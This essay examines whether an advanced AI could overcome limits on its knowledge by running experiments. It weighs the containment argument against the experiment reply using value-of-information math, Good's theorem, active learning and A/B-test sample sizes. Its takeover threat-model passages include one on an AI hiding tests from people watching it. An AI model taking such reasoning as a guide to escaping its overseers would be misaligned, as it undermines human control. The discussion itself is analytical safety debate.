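# Can an AI overcome limits on its information by running experiments?

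## What does it mean to be limited by information rather than by intelligence?

An agent is limited by information when what it has been able to observe restricts how well it can perform, however well it reasons. Suppose a prize is in one of two sealed boxes that look identical, with no clue about which. A child will pick the right box half the time, and so will a genius who has thought about it for a year. Both lack one bit of information, the amount needed to distinguish two equally likely possibilities, and they can get it by opening a box but not by reasoning.

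People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI disagree over how often an AI would be limited by information rather than by intelligence. Some hold that an AI trying to seize power would need knowledge that no amount of thought can produce, and that this makes containment easier. Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. The usual answer is that a capable agent would go and look for the knowledge it lacked. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the general issue in economists' terms in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed asking, in the same way, what runs short once intelligence is plentiful, and information is an obvious candidate.

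### Limits on information and limits on computation

Suppose somebody now leaves a truthful note beside the boxes saying that the prize is in the left one if the billionth decimal digit of pi is even, and in the right one otherwise. The chooser now has enough evidence, since the digits of pi are fixed and the methods for computing them are public. A person with a pencil will still have to guess because of a computation limit, which means that the evidence determines the answer but the agent cannot work it out in the time available. A desktop computer can find the digit in minutes, but without the note, no computer could work out which box holds the prize.

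The data-processing inequality, from information theory, states the difference exactly. Let X be a fact about the world, Y what an agent has observed, and Z anything the agent derives from Y. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. With the bare boxes, I(X;Y) is zero, so nothing the agent derives, however ingenious, carries any information about the prize. With the note, I(X;Y) is one bit, but the inequality does not determine whether the agent can extract it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses the same inequality to mark what an AI can and cannot gain by training on its own output.

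*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the classical measures of information for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games using only the rules and its own practice, with no human games to learn from. Both the rules and the training method are short, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned next to nothing, despite its skill. More computation can greatly improve a player in a game with known rules and nothing hidden, which is one reason such games are a doubtful guide to a world where much is hidden.

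Subtraction can separate the loss caused by limited information from the loss caused by limited intelligence. In *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, Soltanalian (2026) takes as a floor the expected loss that remains when an agent makes the best possible use of all its evidence, and attributes only the loss above that floor to finite memory. He studies what an agent can safely forget, but the same subtraction works for slow reasoning. If choosing the wrong box counts as a loss of 1, the floor without the note is one half, which is also a perfect reasoner's expected loss. With the note, the floor is zero, but the person with the pencil still loses one half on average, entirely because of limited computation. Better reasoning moves an agent's loss towards the floor, but only new evidence can lower the floor.

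An agent can often observe something instead of computing it. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. Finzi and colleagues note that the output of a good one looks random to any observer without the key and with realistic computing power. Because the key determines the string, someone with unlimited time could try every key, though a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Someone who sees the key written down can skip the search. Observation can also replace computation in medicine. According to the essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), even if researchers knew every molecular rule, they often could not deduce what a drug does to a whole body, and the most efficient way to find out is to give it to people and measure. Experiments can therefore relieve some computation limits as well as information limits.

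### Five kinds of unpredictability

"Unpredictable" covers several different troubles, and an experiment does not do the same for each.

The mildest limit on information is a fact that nobody has looked up or measured, such as which box holds the prize, how strong a new alloy is, or whether an office locks its back door at night. One look or one measurement seems to be enough to learn it. But no later test can recover a fact whose traces are gone, such as the exact words of an unrecorded conversation a century ago.

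Noise that averages out over repeated trials is harder to deal with, but still tractable. For example, the share of heads a bent coin gives over many tosses is a stable property of the coin. If the coin is not too lopsided, a hundred tosses measure that share to within about five percentage points and ten thousand to within about half a point, so a hundred times as many tosses give ten times the precision. Even when the share is known, the next toss remains uncertain, to a degree set by the coin's bias. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the term "irreducible error" for error like this, which no forecaster can avoid because chance is part of the phenomenon. Whether it does any harm depends on whether the agent's plan relies on the average or on a single toss.

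In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. In pinball, according to the online essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it strikes a disk, so an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to more than a centimetre after six bounces. A player who measured the starting position five times more precisely could predict one more bounce. Experiments can reveal the rules of such a system and often its long-run averages, but they seem to offer little help in predicting its exact state far ahead.

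People react to being studied, and to predictions about them. A published market forecast can move the market, and a political forecast can change who votes, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Traders also make money by finding patterns and acting on them, which tends to eliminate the patterns. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson suggest in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that markets are for this reason better described as "anti-inductive" than as chaotic. An experimenter can still learn a good deal about people who don't know about the experiment, or who have no reason to change their behaviour because of it. But a result can become unreliable if it changes the behaviour it measured. A firm can test a product on volunteers, for example, but the launch itself will affect how the market receives it.

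Some events happen only once, such as the vote on a particular treaty or a general's first attempt at a coup. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AlphaZero could try a move, see what followed, then return to the same position and try another, which an agent in the world can't do. An agent can experiment on things that resemble the event, such as earlier votes, a simulation or a small rehearsal, but how much the results reveal about the event depends on how close the resemblance is.

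Most important questions involve several of these kinds of uncertainty. Before an election, for example, a party's private membership figures are already recorded and could be looked up, a poll of a thousand voters has noise that a larger poll would reduce, publishing the poll may change turnout, and the election happens only once. An AI trying to predict the result could reduce the first two uncertainties by obtaining the membership figures and polling more voters, but the other two would remain.

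### Watching, experimenting and controlling

Passive observation means recording what would happen anyway. An experiment is an action that an agent takes at least partly to learn from its result. Under this broad definition, opening a box to see what's inside is an experiment. A controlled experiment is a narrower kind that compares cases in which one factor varies while the others are held fixed or balanced out by random assignment.

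A controlled experiment is worth the extra trouble when a hidden factor influences both the thing under study and its apparent effect, a problem statisticians call confounding. For example, a hospital might have a new drug and a thousand patients, half of them mild cases and half severe. The drug helps both groups a little, but doctors give it mostly to the severe cases. The invented figures below show how many patients recover, first when doctors choose who gets the drug and then when the drug is assigned by coin toss.

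| Who gets the drug | Mild cases that recover | Severe cases that recover | All who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose: drug | 94 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 294 of 500 |
| Doctors choose: no drug | 360 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
| Coin chooses: drug | 235 of 250 | 125 of 250 | 360 of 500 |
| Coin chooses: no drug | 225 of 250 | 100 of 250 | 325 of 500 |

Now suppose that the hospital's files record the drug and the outcome but not how ill each patient was. An analyst with only those files sees just the last column. When doctors choose who gets the drug, 59 per cent of the treated recover against 80 per cent of the untreated, so the drug looks harmful. The drug may hurt people, or it may help people but go to the sickest, and the records fit both explanations equally well. A cleverer analyst may think of both, and of several more, but cannot choose between them from the files.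 Ten times as many files of the same kind would not help, since they would repeat the same pattern. Assigning the drug by coin toss does help, because the toss does not depend on how ill anyone is. The two groups are then equally ill on average, and the treated recover more often, 72 per cent against 65.

Observation is sometimes enough. If the files had included severity, the analyst could have compared mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe, and reached the right answer without an experiment. Zenil and colleagues write that several mechanisms may fit the same observations, and that a learner needs interventions, further assumptions or some other identifying information to pick out the true one. Random assignment is useful in practice because it balances even the factors that nobody thought to record.

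### The containment argument and the experiment reply

With these distinctions in place, the argument that information limits would help to contain an advanced AI goes as follows.

1. To take control of important things, such as a government or an economy, an agent has to predict complex systems well enough to plan around them.
2. Those systems are unpredictable in ways that greater intelligence does not cure.
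3. So even a very capable AI that tried to take control would fail, or people would stop it.

Premise 1 gets its appeal from stories like one that AI Impacts retells. An AI shut in a box makes a remark to its keeper, who then takes a slightly different tone with the next person he meets. This leads to a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, ending in nanofactories that can kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call the story ridiculous because the plan would need astonishing foresight at every step, but they grant that few people's worries about AI depend on it. Premise 1 also has to cover other routes to power, which might need much less prediction.

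Several authors support premise 2. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits prediction however intelligent the predictor. Barak and Edelman argue that errors grow as a forecaster looks further ahead, until even the best method does no better than a rule of thumb and extra skill no longer helps. They expect AI to make a superb engineer but a much less remarkable chief executive. As evidence they cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations: men who became doctors averaged 7.4, while those who became heads of companies with 250 or more employees averaged 6.7. These figures are suggestive at best, since, as Heninger and Johnson reply, boards may be trading some intelligence for charisma. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think trained humans are already close to the best that anyone could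 do at forecasting political events and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

None of these writers states the conclusion quite as flatly as line 3 does. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI with long-term plans would have no decisive edge over people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that control becomes "much more tractable". In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes a future in which schemes can be only slightly more complicated than today's before the world's uncertainties make them unworkable. But this is what she thinks would follow if there were little room above human ability, and she guesses that there is a lot.

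One critical response, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, disputes premise 1 on the ground that an agent can sometimes control what it cannot predict. For example, rapid vibration keeps a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright.

The experiment reply is aimed at premise 2. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI, give a version of it in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a more intelligent agent learns more from each experiment, and runs faster, more informative experiments, with more of them in parallel. It also needs fewer experiments, because the data it already has sometimes contain the answer. They accept that the need for data may slow an AI down, but expect the delay to be smaller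 than most people imagine. Zenil and colleagues are far more sceptical about machines that improve themselves, but they allow that an autonomous system could read instruments, run experiments and submit its conjectures to outside checks with little human help.

According to premise 2, the unpredictability of these systems sets a fixed floor on an agent's losses, and greater intelligence can only bring the agent closer to that floor. The experiment reply is that the agent can lower the floor by running tests. Intelligence can't replace the missing information, but it can help the agent work out which test is worth running, find a way to run it, and make good use of the result. The reply succeeds only if a test can reveal the missing information, the agent has the resources to run that test, and whoever is containing the agent has left it some means of doing so.

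## How much is an experiment worth to the agent that runs it?

A test can reduce the smallest loss an agent can achieve. Decision theory measures this reduction with the value of information, which is how much learning something before deciding is expected to improve the decision's payoff. It is in the same units as the payoff, so an agent can compare it directly with what it gives up to run the test.

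Suppose an agent is considering a plan that gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 300 if it fails. If the agent declines, it gains and loses nothing. It puts the chance of success at 0.7 and cares only about its average payoff. Going ahead has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so the agent should decline if it can't learn anything more. The plan breaks even when the chance of success is 0.75, because the expected gain and the expected loss are then both 75.

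### Perfect information and imperfect tests

The University of Illinois engineering course *ECE 307* describes perfect information as the advice of a clairvoyant whose forecasts are always correct. The agent here expects the clairvoyant to predict success 70 per cent of the time, in which case it will go ahead and gain 100. Otherwise it will decline and lose nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore 70 with the forecast and 0 without, so the forecast is worth 70, and no test of the plan's prospects can be worth more.

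In general, let s be a possible state of the world (here, that the plan would succeed or that it would fail), a an action, and u(a,s) the payoff from that action in that state. Then

value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ u(a,s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a,s).

The agent picks the best action for each state separately in the first term, but has to pick one action for all states in the second.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a small trial gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the plan would succeed or fail. In 100 such situations the agent can expect 66 favourable results, 63 from plans that would succeed and 3 from plans that would fail. Going ahead after a favourable result adds 0.63 × 100 − 0.03 × 300 = 54 to its expected payoff. After an unfavourable result the chance of success is only 7 in 34, or about 21 per cent, so the agent declines. The trial is worth 54. With r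 for the result of a test, the formula is

value of a test = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ Σₛ P(s|r) u(a,s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a,s).

Before the trial, the agent's lowest achievable expected loss was 70, compared with what it could make if it knew everything relevant. The trial lowers that minimum to 16.

A less accurate test is worth less, and below an accuracy of 56.25 per cent it is worth nothing. If the test is right with probability q, going ahead only after a favourable result yields 70q − 90(1 − q) on average, or 160q − 90. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time is therefore worth 6. At 55 per cent, the expected value is −2, so the agent would do better to decline whatever the result. Even a favourable result would raise the chance of success only from 70 per cent to 74, just short of the 75 it needs.

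These figures are for an agent that cares only about averages, so the value of a test is also the most the agent should pay for it. For an agent that dislikes risk, the two can differ. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives examples in which the gain in expected utility and the highest acceptable price rank information differently when the information bears on different decisions.

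### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value. The worthless 55 per cent test is an example. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why. When an agent has a limited number of actions, each is usually best over a range of beliefs, and information that shifts the agent's belief within that range doesn't change what it does. Here the agent declines at any chance of success below 75 per cent, so a test has value only if it could raise the agent's estimate past that point.

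Information can therefore bring increasing returns, at least at first. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, note that the original proof assumed finitely many states and possible results, and they give conditions under which the conclusion holds more generally. In the example, one 55 per cent test is worth nothing, but two are worth 2.95 together, because two favourable results raise the chance of success to almost 78 per cent.

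The effect is larger when failure is much worse. If the agent loses 3,000 by failing instead of 300, perfect information would still be worth 70, because an agent that knew a plan would fail would never try it. But a single 90 per cent test would now be worth nothing, because even after a favourable result the risk of failure would be too high to go ahead. Two such tests together would be worth 47.7. An agent that considered tests one at a time, and refused any that wasn't worth running on its own, would never run the first.

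This supports the experiment reply, since a capable agent could plan a series of tests even if the first few are useless on their own. But the arithmetic is correct only if the tests make their mistakes independently. If the second 90 per cent test used the same faulty instrument as the first, and so always gave the same answer, it would add nothing. The number of trials an agent needs also depends on how well it designs them.

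Whitmeyer questions whether small amounts of information must be worthless. Radner and Stiglitz themselves wrote that the answer depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer fixes the quantity and lets the agent choose the most useful test that supplies it. Even a very small amount then has some value, and further amounts never bring increasing returns. In the example, the agent could swap the 55 per cent test for one that usually gives no answer but reveals the truth about once in 145 attempts. Both tests supply the same small number of bits on average, but the second is worth about 0.5 because it can change the decision when it does give an answer. If an adversary chose the form of the test instead, small amounts would almost always be worthless. An agent that can design its own tests therefore has an advantage over one that must use whatever evidence it happens to get.

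### Learning a lot and gaining nothing

Bits measure something different from value. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, and applied it to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world instead of to reach a decision. The expected information gain of an experiment is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that it is expected to bring:

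expected information gain = H(s) − Σᵣ P(r) H(s|r), where H = −Σₛ P(s) log₂ P(s).

H is zero when the agent is certain. With two possibilities, it is highest, at one bit, when they are equally likely. The formula does not include the payoffs. An agent that gives the plan a 70 per cent chance of success has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, all of which the clairvoyant would remove. The table compares the two measures for the original plan, in which failure costs 300.

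| What the agent learns from | Expected information gain (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One test, right 55% of the time | 0.006 | 0 |
| One test, right 60% of the time | 0.024 | 6 |
| One test, right 90% of the time | 0.46 | 54 |
| Two tests, each right 90% of the time | 0.65 | 55.8 |
| Three tests, each right 90% of the time | 0.76 | 65.5 |
| Perfect information | 0.88 | 70 |

The second 90 per cent test adds only 1.8 to the value and the third adds 9.7, even though each test brings fewer bits than the one before. The second test changes the decision only when it contradicts a favourable first result, which happens 9 per cent of the time. The agent's chance of success is then back at 70 per cent, so it declines and avoids an expected loss of 20. The third test matters whenever the first two disagree, which happens 18 per cent of the time. The agent is then back at 70 per cent, so the third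 test is worth 54 to it, just as the first test was, and 18 per cent of 54 is 9.7.

An experiment can be informative about the right question and still be useless. An inspection that finds a fatal flaw in one in five doomed plans and never raises a false alarm provides 0.11 bits, more than four times as many as the 60 per cent test. If the inspector finds a flaw, the agent declines, as it would have done without the inspection. If the inspector finds nothing, the chance of success rises only to 74.5 per cent, and the agent still declines. The inspection is therefore worth nothing, while the 60 per cent test is worth 6.

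The gap between the two measures depends on the decision. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argues that the distinction between measures that use an agent's payoffs and those that use only its probabilities is less sharp than it may seem. For instance, suppose an agent only has to state a probability of success, and its payoff is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Then the value of any test equals its expected information gain. A forecaster may be in roughly this position, but an agent choosing between two courses of action usually isn't.

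### When one experiment is better for everybody

A change in the stakes can reverse the ranking of the inspection and the 60 per cent test. If failure cost 200, the agent would go ahead without any test, for an expected payoff of 10, but a warning of failure could now change its mind. The inspection would be worth 12 and the 60 per cent test only 8.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent could achieve with the first any pattern of expected losses that it could achieve with the second. This holds if the agent can imitate the second experiment by adding noise to the first. For example, an agent with the 90 per cent test could imitate the 60 per cent test perfectly by reversing three-eighths of its results at random. Since the agent can always discard accuracy this way, no agent that uses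 its evidence well could prefer the less accurate test.

Blackwell also proved the converse for two possible states: if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, it can imitate the other. He did not then know whether this held for more than two. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with a proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction. With two states, the comparison depends on the rates of false alarms and misses. The inspection gives no false alarms but misses four doomed plans out of five. The 60 per cent test makes each kind of error 40 per cent of the time. Neither can imitate the other, so which is better depends on the agent's stakes and beliefs.

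Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no general agreement on what should count as a valid measure of an experiment's information. So the number of experiments an AI runs, or the number of bits they yield, is a poor guide to how much they help it. That also depends on which decisions the AI faces and how close it already is to changing its mind.

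### Is free evidence ever worth refusing?

None of the tests above had a negative value. This follows from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free evidence never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle Good was answering, which came from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from its jockey's name alone, or from the jockey's name and many other facts. Each figure may be correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why the second is a better guide to betting. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well by using the extra facts.

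The proof compares choosing an action before seeing the test result with choosing one afterwards. Let f(a,r) be what action a contributes to the expected payoff in the cases where the test gives result r. An agent that acts without the test must choose one action for all results, so the best it can expect is maxₐ Σᵣ f(a,r). An agent that sees the result first can choose a different action for each one, so it can expect Σᵣ maxₐ f(a,r). The second sum can't be smaller, because the agent can still choose the same action for every result. With the 90 per cent test and the original stakes, going ahead contributes 54 after a favourable result and −74 after an unfavourable one. Without the test, the agent can expect −20 if it goes ahead or 0 if it declines. With the test, it can go ahead only after a favourable result and expect 54. The two sums are equal only if some single action is best after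 every possible result, as declining is with the 55 per cent test.

Others had reached versions of the theorem earlier. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof in an unpublished note. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, published a proof in 1954.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof's assumptions. One is that the experiment doesn't change the thing under study. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

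The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action given them. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The prisoner would do better not to look at the result. An agent that reads too much into noisy results could also lose by collecting them. If the agent in the example mistook the 55 per cent test for a 90 per cent one, it would go ahead after every favourable result and lose 2 on average, when it could have declined and lost nothing. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real AI will benefit from every free test.

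The theorem also depends on how the agent rates its actions. An agent that follows evidential decision theory rates an action by how good the world is likely to be if it takes that action, even when the action is only a sign of a good outcome and not its cause. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for such an agent, using a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to also take a second box, which is open and holds a thousand dollars. She offers the agent a free look inside the closed box, and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. The agent knows that after looking it would take both boxes, whatever it saw. Since taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty, it refuses to look. The theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which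 rates actions by what they cause.

### Costs and other people

Most evidence isn't free, and an agent should refuse a test that costs more than it is worth. Judging this can require looking more than one test ahead. Suppose each 90 per cent test costs 5. After subtracting the cost of testing, the agent's expected payoff is 49 with one test, 45.8 with two, and 50.5 with three. An agent that bought another test only if that test would cover its own cost would stop after the first and miss the best of these three options.

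Other people create a different kind of exception, because their response to the evidence can change the agent's prospects. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, describes a market in claims to next year's corn, each of which delivers only in a particular state of the world. In his numerical example, everyone starts with claims to 200 units in the good state and 80 in the bad one. A trader who secretly learns that the good state is coming can sell his claim to the 80 units, which he knows is worthless, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns it at the same time, prices adjust immediately and nobody gains.

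When people start out with different holdings, public news can leave all of them worse off in expectation. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, and the reverse is true for her neighbour. If both summers are equally likely, they can agree to share and be sure of 50 sacks each. But if somebody announces the weather before they agree, the farmer with the good harvest has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each can still expect 50 sacks on average, but now risks having none. Hirshleifer concludes that people who dislike risk would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. He adds that the news may still be worth having if it comes in time for people to change what they produce, for instance by planting a different crop.

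The harm in Hirshleifer's market comes from everyone hearing the news. An agent can also suffer because others find out that it has run a test, even if they never learn the result. In the version of the plan where failure loses 200, going ahead without a test is worth 10, and a free 90 per cent test that nobody notices raises this to 57. But if a rival sees the agent testing, guesses its plan and takes precautions that cut the chance of success from 70 per cent to 20, the agent's expected payoff falls to 2, even if it knows about the precautions and makes the best use of the result. That is less than the 10 it could have expected by going ahead without testing. An AI working against people who watch it would therefore have to consider the risk of their noticing a test when deciding whether to run it.

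## How many experiments does good design save?

The number of tests an agent needs can depend heavily on which tests it picks. Suppose a program worked originally but crashes after 1,000 successive changes. One change introduced the fault, and every version from that change onwards crashes. If a programmer tests versions at random, without repeats, she can identify the change only after testing both the version just before it and the version just after it, which takes about 670 tests on average. If she instead tests the middle version each time, each result rules out about half the remaining changes, and ten tests are always enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With a million changes, random testing would take about 670,000 tests on average, and halving would take at most 20.

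Expected information gain explains the difference. A test that splits the remaining suspects evenly gives one bit of information. Testing the first changed version would give only 0.011 bits, since it almost certainly works. After a few random tests, most further random tests give no information, because the programmer could already have predicted their results.

### When tests make mistakes

Now suppose that each test gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Plain halving works badly, because one wrong answer discards the culprit for good, and the chance that all ten answers are right is only 11 per cent. If the programmer ran each test fifteen times and went with the majority, she would find the culprit about 96 per cent of the time, but it would take 150 tests.

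She can do better by keeping every change as a candidate and adjusting its probability. Gretta and Price (2023) describe the method in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. The programmer begins with equal probabilities and tests the version that divides the total probability in half. If it crashes, she multiplies the probability of every change up to that version by 1.6 and of every later change by 0.4. Then she finds the new halfway point and tests again. Gretta and Price quote a 1974 formula by which a search of this kind needs about 59 tests on average to be 95 per cent reliable.

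No choice of tests could reduce the number much below that. Identifying one change among 1,000 takes 9.97 bits of information. A test with a 20 per cent error rate gives at most 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits, where H is the uncertainty that the errors create. The programmer therefore needs at least about 9.97 / 0.28 ≈ 36 tests to be nearly certain. The same division gives the other entries in this table.

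| Error rate of each test | Fewest tests, 1,000 changes | Fewest tests, 1,000,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 36 | 72 |
| 45% | 1,380 | 2,760 |
| 49% | 34,500 | 69,100 |

Having a thousand times as many suspects only doubles the number of tests needed, but an error rate close to one half increases it far more. A test that is wrong with probability ½ − ε provides about 2.9ε² bits of information when ε is small, so halving its advantage over a coin toss quadruples the number of tests.

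In many real searches the error rate also rises near the answer. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Far above that dose nearly every animal dies, but close to it, one animal's fate is little better than a coin toss for judging whether the dose is too high. An agent that needs only a roughly correct dose can avoid most of the extra experiments this requires.

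### Questions that rule out one candidate at a time

Halving is the standard example of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. Suppose a learner must find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. If the rule is a single threshold and the labels contain no errors, the learner needs about 1/ε labels when the examples are random but only about log(1/ε) when it chooses them, an exponential saving.

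This saving does not extend to every problem, even without noise. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that it fails for some rules of the form "everything between these two points". Imagine a row of 1,000 lamps with one unbroken stretch of dead ones. If the stretch may be a single lamp, finding a working lamp rules out almost nothing else, and even the best plan may take 999 checks. If the stretch is at least 100 lamps long, the learner can check every hundredth lamp until it finds a dead one, then find both ends of the stretch by halving, which takes at most 24 checks in total. The saving therefore depends on which possible answer is true, as well as on the kind of rule.

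Hanneke and Yang found in 2015 that, when the labels are free of errors and the learner picks from a given set of examples, a kind of rule allows an exponential saving exactly when its star number is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of examples for which some baseline rule has, for each example in the set, a rival rule that disagrees with it on that example and no other in the set. With the lamps, the baseline is "all of them work" and the rivals are "only lamp 1 is dead", "only lamp 2 is dead" and so on, so the star number grows without limit as the row gets longer. A threshold has a star number of two, so it allows an exponential saving.

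A learner can sometimes escape this limit by inventing its own examples. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider points around a curve that an unknown straight line divides into two classes. The line may cut off just one point, so a learner that asks only about points on the curve may have to check them one by one. If it can also ask about points elsewhere in the plane, it can narrow down the line's position by something like halving the possibilities with each question. Inventing examples does not help when the unknown class is a stretch of a line, because a very short stretch could still be anywhere.

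A different instrument might help even then. If the learner could test whether a group of lamps contained a dead one, it would find a single dead lamp with ten measurements. An agent that can build new instruments may therefore save more experiments than an agent that can only choose where to point an existing instrument. But Wang and Dughmi note that invented questions can be unnatural or hard to interpret, which matters when a person has to answer them.

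### Errors that no rule can avoid

The noisy program tests still allowed an exponential saving because the error rate was fixed and the true answer was among the suspects. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) traces this observation to *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006). Kääriäinen also showed that if some labels are nearly coin tosses, the number of labels the learner needs can grow as 1/ε², where ε is now how close the learner must come to the best rule it is considering. The same can happen with perfectly accurate labels if the true rule is not among the learner's candidates. An agent with the wrong set of hypotheses can therefore lose the benefit of well-chosen questions even if every answer is correct.

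The remaining saving depends on η, the error rate of the best rule under consideration. Kääriäinen proved that for some data any active learner needs on the order of η²/ε² labels to come within ε of that error rate. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised this lower bound to dη²/ε², where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. A learner with random examples needs about dη/ε². In these worst cases, choosing examples therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most about 1/η. For example, if d is 10, η is 10 per cent and ε is one percentage point, a learner needs about 10,000 random labels or at least 1,000 chosen ones, ignoring constant factors. If η were 25 per cent, the reduction would be at most about fourfold.

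Inventing examples does not remove the need for such queries either. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers a dividing line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that leaves one class much rarer than the other. Without noise, a learner can find members of the rare class with few queries by asking about points extremely far out, but with noise, some of the queries used to find them are unavoidable.

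Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that when no candidate rule is perfect, choosing examples always reduces the main term in the number of labels, by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate. Earlier general results had guaranteed an improvement only in restricted cases. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy showed that if the learner may decline to classify some cases, for a penalty just below the average penalty of a random guess, it recovers exponential savings wherever the noiseless problem allows them. It no longer needs thousands of labels to decide which answer is slightly more likely when the two are almost equally likely.

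The gains from good design can be modest in practice. *Stable AGN/SFG classification with minimal labels* (2026) describes a program that sorts galaxies by whether their activity comes from a central black hole or from forming stars. With labels for 100 randomly chosen galaxies, it averaged 0.899 on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When the program selected half of the 100 galaxies, picking those whose classification was least certain, the average over 1,000 runs rose to 0.928.

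### Why small effects are expensive

Many experiments compare two averages instead of searching for a boundary. For example, a shop might want to know whether a new web page raises the share of visitors who buy something from 5 per cent to 6. It can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old page or the new one and compares the outcomes. Chance will make the two groups differ a little, so the groups have to be large enough for a real difference to stand out.

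Let d be the true difference, s² the variance of one person's outcome, and n the number of people in each group. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of √(2s²/n). By convention, experimenters usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The first condition requires an observed difference of about 1.96 standard errors, and the second requires the true difference to lie another 0.84 above that. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors gives n = 15.7s²/d². Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounded this up to a rule that statisticians could memorise:

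n = 16s²/d² in each group.

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5 per cent. Telling 5 per cent from 6 therefore takes 16 × 0.0475/0.01² = 7,600 people per group. Telling 5 per cent from 5.1 takes 760,000, because an effect a tenth of the size needs a hundred times as many people. (Lehr averages the two rates before computing the variance, which gives about 8,300 and 767,000.)

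Rare outcomes require even larger samples. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) gives the rule in relative terms. The required sample grows with the square of the outcome's variability relative to its average, and shrinks with the square of the percentage change the experimenter wants to detect. If something happens to one person in 10,000, detecting a 20% increase in its rate takes about four million people per group.

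Good design can reduce the variance. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend blocking, which means dividing people into groups and making comparisons within each group, when people in a group resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. In the hospital example, 90 per cent of mild cases and 40 per cent of severe cases recovered without the drug. Comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe would remove the variation between those groups and reduce the number of patients needed by about a quarter.

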